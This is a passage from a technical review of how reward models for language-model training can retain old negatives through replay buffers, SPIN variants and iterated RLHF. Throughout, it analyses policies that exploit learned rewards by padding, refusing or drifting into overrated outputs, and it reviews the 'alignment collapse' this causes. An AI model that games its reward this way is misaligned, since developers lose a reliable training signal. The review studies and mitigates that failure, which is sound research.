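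Some of R-AIRL's negatives don't depend on the current policy. A program makes them by corrupting demonstrations, for instance by changing a number or flipping an arithmetic sign, so the critic never stops training on such mistakes. A developer could do the same for any failure that a program can easily produce, such as refusals or padding. This wouldn't cover exploits that nobody anticipated, which are the main reason to store the policy's past outputs.

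### Methods that use only current negatives

*AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also uses a replay buffer, but stores the policy's correct solutions in it as positive examples. The method periodically removes weak entries and adds new correct solutions. All the negatives come from the current policy.

This reverses the effect of historical negatives. If the stored solutions have density $p_B$, the optimal reward is $\log(p_B/\pi)$, which is high for correct solutions that the policy used to produce but now rarely produces. The buffer therefore pulls the policy back towards its old successes but does not push it away from its old failures.

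The method raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average score from 48.9 to 57.5 on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. But Jin and colleagues combine the learned reward with a reward for correct final answers. If the discriminator forgot an old mistake, the correctness reward would still penalize it. So the result is weak evidence about how well it works to use only the latest policy's outputs as negatives in a task such as poetry, where the reward model is the only signal.

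Adversarial distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a stronger model's answers, is closer to that situation. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to a proprietary model whose internal probabilities are hidden. In the objective that *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives for this family of methods, the negatives come only from the current student. The same paper cites the distillation paper for a warning that, with only one discriminator update per policy update, the discriminator falls behind and its reward becomes noisy and easy to exploit. This problem comes from learning too slowly rather than from forgetting. More discriminator updates on current outputs would help with the lag, but could make forgetting worse by overwriting faster what the discriminator learned from earlier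 outputs.

### Comparing the designs

| Method | What the buffer holds | How far back it goes | Share of negatives from the past | Effect of removing the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColdGANs | Generated text | Last $K$ steps | 1% of all training examples | BLEU-4 changed by 0.03 and 0.14 |
| RARO | Every policy answer, with its demonstration | Whole run | 50% | Accuracy fell from 41.3% to 35.4% on one task |
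| VARL | Outputs that pass the checker | Recent window, plus a reservoir over the whole run | 50% from the reservoir, and some of the window | Not tested |
| R-AIRL | Traces sorted into good and bad | Last 50 batches | About 98%, if sampling is even | Not tested |
| AIRL-S | Correct solutions, used as positives | Until pruned | None | No old negatives to remove |

The evidence for the buffer therefore consists of two ablations, which disagree. The history share was 1% in ColdGANs and 50% in RARO, but the setups also differed in other ways. ColdGANs updated a separate discriminator at the end of each epoch, whereas RARO updates a shared model at every step. ColdGANs was also stable without its buffer, so replay had little to fix. Given these other differences, the two results don't show how the buffer's effect depends on the history share, or that 1% is too low.

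A better experiment would train RARO on DeepMath with replayed past outputs at shares of 0%, 1%, 10% and 50%, using several seeds for each. A small share avoids most of the bias from mixing old and current outputs, but each old failure then rarely appears in a batch.

### How often a stored failure comes up

VARL's settings make it possible to estimate that room. Each discriminator batch has 1,024 examples, of which 512 are negatives, and 256 of those come from the reservoir. Suppose that training runs for 1,000 steps, and that for 20 steps early on the policy fixed bugs by rewriting the whole program. If every step adds about the same number of outputs, rewrites make up 2% of the reservoir. An average batch then contains

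$$0.02 \times 256 \approx 5$$

of them, or 1% of the 512 negatives. RARO's buffer would give the same failure the same 1%. R-AIRL's would give it up to 40% of the policy traces while it was recent, and nothing 50 batches later.

The number of these negatives per batch depends heavily on the length of the run. VARL's actual bug-fixing run took about 172 steps (22,000 examples at 128 prompts per step), far fewer than 1,000. Twenty steps of rewrites would fill 12% of that run's reservoir and supply about 30 negatives per batch. In a run of 4,000 steps, they would supply 1.3 per batch, and more than a quarter of batches would contain none. A uniform reservoir does not single out old failures for removal, but it dilutes every failure as training goes on.

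Whether five per batch is enough depends on what they have to do. They are enough to define the right answer. Fewer than 1% of batches would contain no rewrites at all. If experts rewrite the whole program once in 1,000 fixes, the optimal discriminator gives a rewrite a score of

$$D^* = \frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.01} \approx 0.09,$$

far below the ½ that it gives to outputs that policy and experts produce equally often. If experts rewrote programs in 1% of cases, the score would be ½ and the penalty would disappear.

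They may not be enough to keep the discriminator near that optimum while it learns something else. In the two-feature example from earlier, the reward model's first update made it reject refusals but reward length, so the policy switched to padding. Suppose that each later update uses 99% padded answers and 1% old refusals, with the same learning rate of 1. Even so, refusals outscore the demonstration after two updates and stay above it for more than 80 updates before the replayed refusals bring their score back down. With 10% refusals, they never outscore the demonstration, whose margin over them falls from 2.50 to 0.26 and then recovers.

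A real reward model has many more features and takes smaller steps, so these counts don't transfer. But the example shows that a rare negative can fix the final answer yet leave a long gap during which the policy could exploit the old failure. Eighty updates would be almost half of VARL's bug-fixing run.

#### Replaying failures that are slipping

Prioritised sampling, which AlphaStar used to choose past opponents, could close much of that gap. It would draw stored outputs more often when the reward model is getting them wrong. Suppose the demonstration outscores a rewrite in only 60% of comparisons, but outscores everything else in the reservoir 90% of the time. With AlphaStar's squared weighting, each rewrite gets a weight of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and every other output $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The share of rewrites among the reservoir's negatives becomes

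$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.16}{0.02 \times 0.16 + 0.98 \times 0.01} \approx 25\%.$$

That is about 63 per batch, or 12% of all the negatives, instead of 5. Once the reward model rejects rewrites 90% of the time again, the number falls back to 5. The developer gets the extra examples only when they are useful, without having to raise the overall history share.

Keeping the priorities current takes little computation with a discriminator like VARL's, which outputs a score without generating text. It takes more in RARO, where each extra comparison requires generating more reasoning.

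With a larger reservoir, each batch still contains five rewrites on average, but they are drawn from a larger pool of different rewrites. A reservoir of 10,000 outputs would hold about 200 rewrites, and each would appear roughly once in 40 batches. A reservoir of 500 would hold about 10, each appearing in roughly every other batch, and a large discriminator could memorise them. Prioritised sampling makes this worse, since 63 draws from 10 stored rewrites would repeat each one about six times in a single batch. Text takes little storage, so there is no good reason to keep the reservoir small.

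## Carrying old negatives from one training round to the next

In round-based training, the developer has to choose which earlier sets of outputs to keep. If the reward model restarts from its original weights each round, it can learn about earlier outputs only from those sets. If it continues from its latest weights, a long round on new data can overwrite what it learned before, as Liang and colleagues found with discriminators.

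Keeping all the old outputs also makes them a large share of the negatives. If a developer weights all the sets equally, old outputs make up half of the negatives in the second round, two-thirds in the third and three-quarters in the fourth. In the earlier examples, a 10% share was enough to protect against old refusals with little overshoot.

### SPIN and its two-policy mixture

A well-known round-based method for learning from demonstrations is SPIN, or self-play fine-tuning, which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced. It has no separate reward model. Instead, it takes the closed form for the best policy under a KL penalty, uses the last round's policy $\pi_t$ as the reference, and solves for the reward that would make the new policy $\pi_\theta$ optimal:

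$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)},$$

plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. SPIN puts this reward into the pairwise loss, with a demonstration as the better answer and an output of $\pi_t$ as the negative. Training the reward and training the policy are then the same step.

At the start of a round, the new policy is a copy of $\pi_t$, so the reward is zero for every output and carries nothing over from earlier rounds. Updating the reference each round still preserves the effect of every earlier reward in the policy.

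Chen and colleagues show that if a round reaches its optimum, the next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1} \;\propto\; \pi_t \left(\frac{p_E}{\pi_t}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

As in the two-answer example, one round trained to the optimum makes the policy match the experts exactly at $\beta = 1$ and overshoot at smaller values. At $\beta = 0.5$, the policy would go from 40% short answers to 96%, return to 40% in the next round, and keep alternating. At $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the released code, each swing would be larger than the last. In practice, each round stops long before the optimum, and SPIN's average score on six benchmarks rose steadily from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds in the original experiments.

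SPIN's written algorithm uses negatives from the latest policy only, but in the experiments, later rounds also included the previous round's outputs, according to both the paper's description of the set-up and the instructions for the code that Chen and colleagues released. This doubled the synthetic data from 50,000 to 100,000 responses. Alami and colleagues report that SPIN's developers see the mixture as a form of regularisation.

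It's not obvious why the mixture would help. If $q$ is an even mixture of the last two policies, $p_E/q$ replaces $p_E/\pi_t$ in the formula above. Small swings around the experts' distribution then die out only if $\beta$ is above 0.5, the same threshold as with one policy. The mixture also causes the overshoot described earlier. At $\beta = 1$, a policy that moved from 40% to the correct 80% in one round would move to 91% in the next. If mixing stabilises real training, the reason is probably something this calculation leaves out, such as the larger and more varied dataset.

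### Testing longer histories

Alami and colleagues tested the mixture with a variant called α-SPIN, whose reference is a blend of the last policy and the original model. They trained gemma-2b, a two-billion-parameter model, on chat conversations. The table shows average scores on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

| Source of negatives | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last policy | 46.63 | 46.57 | 46.69 |
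| Last two policies | 46.65 | 47.19 | 47.60 |

Both versions appear to have trained on the same number of pairs, so data volume doesn't explain the difference. But the final gap is only 0.91 points, and more than half of it comes from GSM8K. In round 1, both versions used only negatives from the original model, so they should have differed only by chance, yet their GSM8K scores were 1.13 points apart. With one score per setting, it is hard to say how much of the final gap is noise.

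The one-policy version also didn't visibly cycle. Its average barely moved, which looks more like it had stopped learning. Alami and colleagues did not check whether old kinds of answer came back, so the second policy may have helped by making the negatives more varied.

Their results for the full history, the version that corresponds to fictitious play, are mixed. It slightly improved α-SPIN's answers in writing, the humanities and science on a test of multi-turn conversation, but slightly worsened its reasoning. The gains were clearer for ordinary SPIN. These results appear only as charts. There were also so few rounds that the full history was hardly longer than a two-policy one, with just three policies even in the fourth round.

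#### Keeping the first policy's outputs

A simpler option is to keep only the outputs of the starting policy. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, do this in a method called T-SPIN. Each training example has a demonstration $y_E$, an output $y'$ from the latest policy and an output $y_0$ from the first one. With their default settings, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(s(y_E) - s(y')\big) \;-\; 0.1\,\log\sigma\big(s(y') - s(y_0)\big),$$

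where the score $s$ is the log-probability under the policy in training. The first term loses its direction when the policy's outputs become indistinguishable from demonstrations, but the second still has something to compare.

The table shows average scores on ten benchmarks for a seven-billion-parameter model. SPIN used only the latest policy's outputs here.

| Round | SPIN | T-SPIN without first-policy outputs | T-SPIN |
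|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.07 | 39.75 | 39.75 |
| 2 | 39.84 | 39.45 | 42.56 |
| 3 | 41.14 | 41.63 | 42.79 |
| 4 | 40.92 | 41.64 | 43.23 |
| 5 | 40.62 | 41.79 | 43.47 |

Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of the old outputs, which added 1.68 points by round 5. About half of that gain came from one instruction-following test. Without the old outputs, the GSM8K score swung from 36.2 to 29.9, then to 41.7 and 38.1, whereas with them it stayed near 40.7 from round 2 onwards. These swings are better evidence of instability than α-SPIN provides, but a benchmark score can swing without the policy returning to its old answers.

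T-SPIN also ranks old outputs below newer outputs rather than directly below demonstrations. Its protection is narrow because a failure that first appears in round 2 and disappears by round 4 never enters the stored set. The second term doesn't vanish when the policy matches the experts, so it should push the policy away from its starting habits, including good ones. The term's small weight of 0.1 limits this effect.

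#### Replay with a handful of demonstrations

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct test of old negatives in round-based training. Its method, DITTO, adapts a model to one person's writing from fewer than ten demonstrations. It uses direct preference optimisation, so the policy again acts as its own reward model. In each batch, 70% of the comparisons rank a demonstration above a current output, 20% rank a demonstration above an older policy's output, and 10% rank a newer policy's output above an older one's. Among the comparisons that include a demonstration, about 22% use an older policy's output as the negative.

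Shaikh and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on seven texts by each of ten authors, and GPT-4 judged which version's output sounded more like the author. The full method had a win rate of 70.1%. Removing the replayed negatives lowered this to 63.6%, and removing the comparisons between policies lowered it to 68.1%. Drawing every negative from the starting policy lowered it further, to 57.3%, so fresh negatives mattered more than old ones. Updating the reference model every round, as SPIN does, caused the largest drop, to 45.8%.

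This result supports including a modest share of old outputs, which were ranked below real demonstrations, as they would be in reward-model training. But Shaikh and colleagues added replay to reduce overfitting, which is a greater risk with seven demonstrations than with thousands, and they didn't measure forgetting or cycling. Some of the benefit may again come from having more varied negatives, since raising the number of sampled negatives per demonstration from two to ten improved the win rate by 21%.

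### Keeping labelled comparisons

There is more evidence about retention from *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, in which the reward model learns from people's choices between two outputs. In each round of *iterated* RLHF, people label outputs from the newest policy, and the developer trains a new reward model and then uses it to train the policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compares three ways of handling labels from earlier rounds.

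The researchers used a seven-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers, so they could measure how well each policy satisfied the "true" preferences. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the learned reward models had 70 million. In each round, they collected comparisons for 1,000 prompts, trained a reward model from the same starting weights, and ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They ran four rounds, using eight random seeds for most settings and four for the latest-only setting.

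| Data for the reward model | Comparisons in round 4 | From the latest policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | 1,000 | Much better than round 1 |
| Equal samples from every round | 1,000 | about 250 | Slightly better than latest-only |
| All rounds together | 4,000 | 1,000 | Best |

Keeping everything had the clearest advantage when the policy had moved a moderate distance from its starting point. At greater distances, the round 1 policy's true score collapsed below zero, while the scores of all three iterated versions stayed positive.

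The middle row has the same history share as the bottom row, 75%, but barely beats using no history at all. The gain from keeping everything therefore seems to come mostly from having four times as much data. Wolf and colleagues make the same connection, citing earlier work in which larger training sets made reward models harder to exploit. A fourth version with 4,000 new comparisons from the latest policy would show whether old data have any advantage beyond their volume. Even if old comparisons don't reduce forgetting, keeping them can be worthwhile because it adds data without more labelling.

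The sampled version used three-quarters less current data and performed no worse, which also shows that old comparisons were about as useful as new ones.

Another reason to expect old data to help in this experiment is that the policy restarted from the same supervised checkpoint every round, so it produced outputs like its early ones again and the reward model had to score them. A reward model trained only on the latest outputs could easily have scored these badly. It did nearly as well as the sampled version, which suggests that it still scored early outputs adequately without training on them. Because these reward models started from pretrained language models, the result is also mild evidence that pretraining protects against forgetting.

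#### Why labels make retention safer

These results don't transfer directly to reward models trained on demonstrations. A person's preference between two old outputs stays valid when the policy changes. Keeping it adds information without biasing the reward, so the main drawback is longer training. An old output used as a negative has no such preference label, which is why the stored outputs in the earlier example led to a penalty on style A. A person comparing styles A and B would prefer each about half the time, however many old comparisons the developer kept. RLHF's benefit from keeping all its data therefore doesn't show that a 75% history share is safe for unlabelled negatives.

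Companies have used iterated RLHF for several years. Wolf and colleagues trace it to Bai and colleagues (2022), who restarted the policy from its supervised checkpoint each round. Bai and colleagues wanted more data on high-scoring answers, where their reward model was unreliable. *CharacterFlywheel* and Bai and colleagues both relied on labelled comparisons, and neither had to worry about overshoot.

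### Keeping old reward models

A developer can also keep the old reward models instead of their data. Wolf and colleagues tried three ways of combining them: averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging their weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none clearly beat using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved a lot, and by round 4 they performed almost as well as keeping all the data.

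The two-feature example shows how taking the lowest score can help prevent forgetting. The first two rows below give the scores after the first and second updates.

| | Demonstration | Refusal | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 0.50 | −2.00 | 2.00 |
| Second reward model | 1.32 | 1.27 | −1.27 |
| Lower of the two | 0.50 | −2.00 | −1.27 |

Taking the lower score puts both failures well below the demonstration, because one low score is enough. Averaging does this too, but with smaller margins. Taking the lower score also makes mistakes permanent, since a good style that any early reward model scored low will always keep that low score. It also requires the models' scores to be on a common scale and every saved model to score every output.

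#### Restarting or continuing the policy

Restarting the policy from its supervised checkpoint each round was the most reliable choice in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Policies that continued from the previous round after exploiting a reward model got worse again in round 2, and their average true score never rose above zero in rounds 3 and 4, even though the reward model's data included samples from every round. Starting from a point between the previous round's initial and final weights worked better, but some badly damaged runs still didn't recover.

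This failure is nearly the opposite of cycling. The continuing policies had lost much of their randomness, so they rarely produced anything better for the reward model to reward, and even good data about old failures can't help a policy that no longer explores. The study's opening question was whether iterated RLHF might repeat the same exploitation in different forms, but it measured true scores rather than whether particular outputs returned.

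### Alignment collapse

Retraining the reward model on the policy's own outputs could also create a problem. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out that the policy's outputs determine what the next reward model learns, but ordinary training does not account for this. The policy moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates. Retraining may correct that error, but by then the policy has moved to another region of outputs that the data cover poorly. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting loss of quality *alignment collapse*.

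They derive the reward that a policy would maximise if it took its effect on the reward model into account:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\; I(x,y) \big\rangle.$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is the change in the reward model's best parameters if output $y$ gets slightly more weight in its training data, and $\bar g$ is the direction in parameter space that most increases the policy's average reward. Ordinary training drops the second term. For a reward model trained to predict a true score $U$, a simplified version of that term is

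$$-\big(r_\phi(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big\|^2,$$

which penalises overrated outputs and favours underrated ones.

#### Does it survive data retention?

In the paper's small simulation, the policy still collapsed when training used a sliding window of recent samples, but not when it used the full history. The policy chose points in a ten-dimensional space, and the true score had a single peak. A small neural network learned the scores from five new samples per iteration over 4,000 iterations. With ordinary training and a window of 50 samples, the policy first approached the peak and then drifted away.

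Gauthier and colleagues then varied the size of the buffer, using five seeds for each size. Windows of 1, 50 and 500 samples did not reliably prevent the collapse. Even the largest covered only the last 100 iterations, or 2.5% of the run, so most of the early data was gone. Keeping every sample brought the policy close to the peak. A larger reward model also largely eliminated the collapse, even with a window of 50 samples. The original network was apparently too small to represent the true score well from recent samples alone.

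As in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, a longer history also meant more data, because the full buffer ended with 20,000 samples. Testing a reservoir of 500 samples drawn evenly from the whole run would separate the effect of a longer history from that of more data. If the reservoir prevented the collapse, how far back the samples go would matter more than how many there are. The samples were also stored with their true scores, so keeping them could not cause the overshoot that unlabelled negatives can.

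The correction works differently from a buffer. Without access to true scores, Gauthier and colleagues estimate it from the change in an output's score between two successive reward-model checkpoints. In the Dirac-GAN, adding $\gamma$ times the current rate of change of the score to the policy's reward would give, near the equilibrium,

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} \approx \tfrac12\Big(w - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\theta\Big).$$

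The new term pulls the answers back towards the right length, so the rotation dies out for any small positive $\gamma$. This works without any memory in the reward model.

They also tested the correction on a one-billion-parameter language model over 500 iterations. In comparisons on questions that invite false answers, the version that used the simulated labeller's true preferences beat ordinary training in 63% of decided cases, and the version that used only successive checkpoints won 55%. They trained only the reward model's final layer, using each new comparison as it arrived. They didn't vary how much old data the reward model kept, so it is unclear whether a full history would protect a language model as well as it protected the small network.
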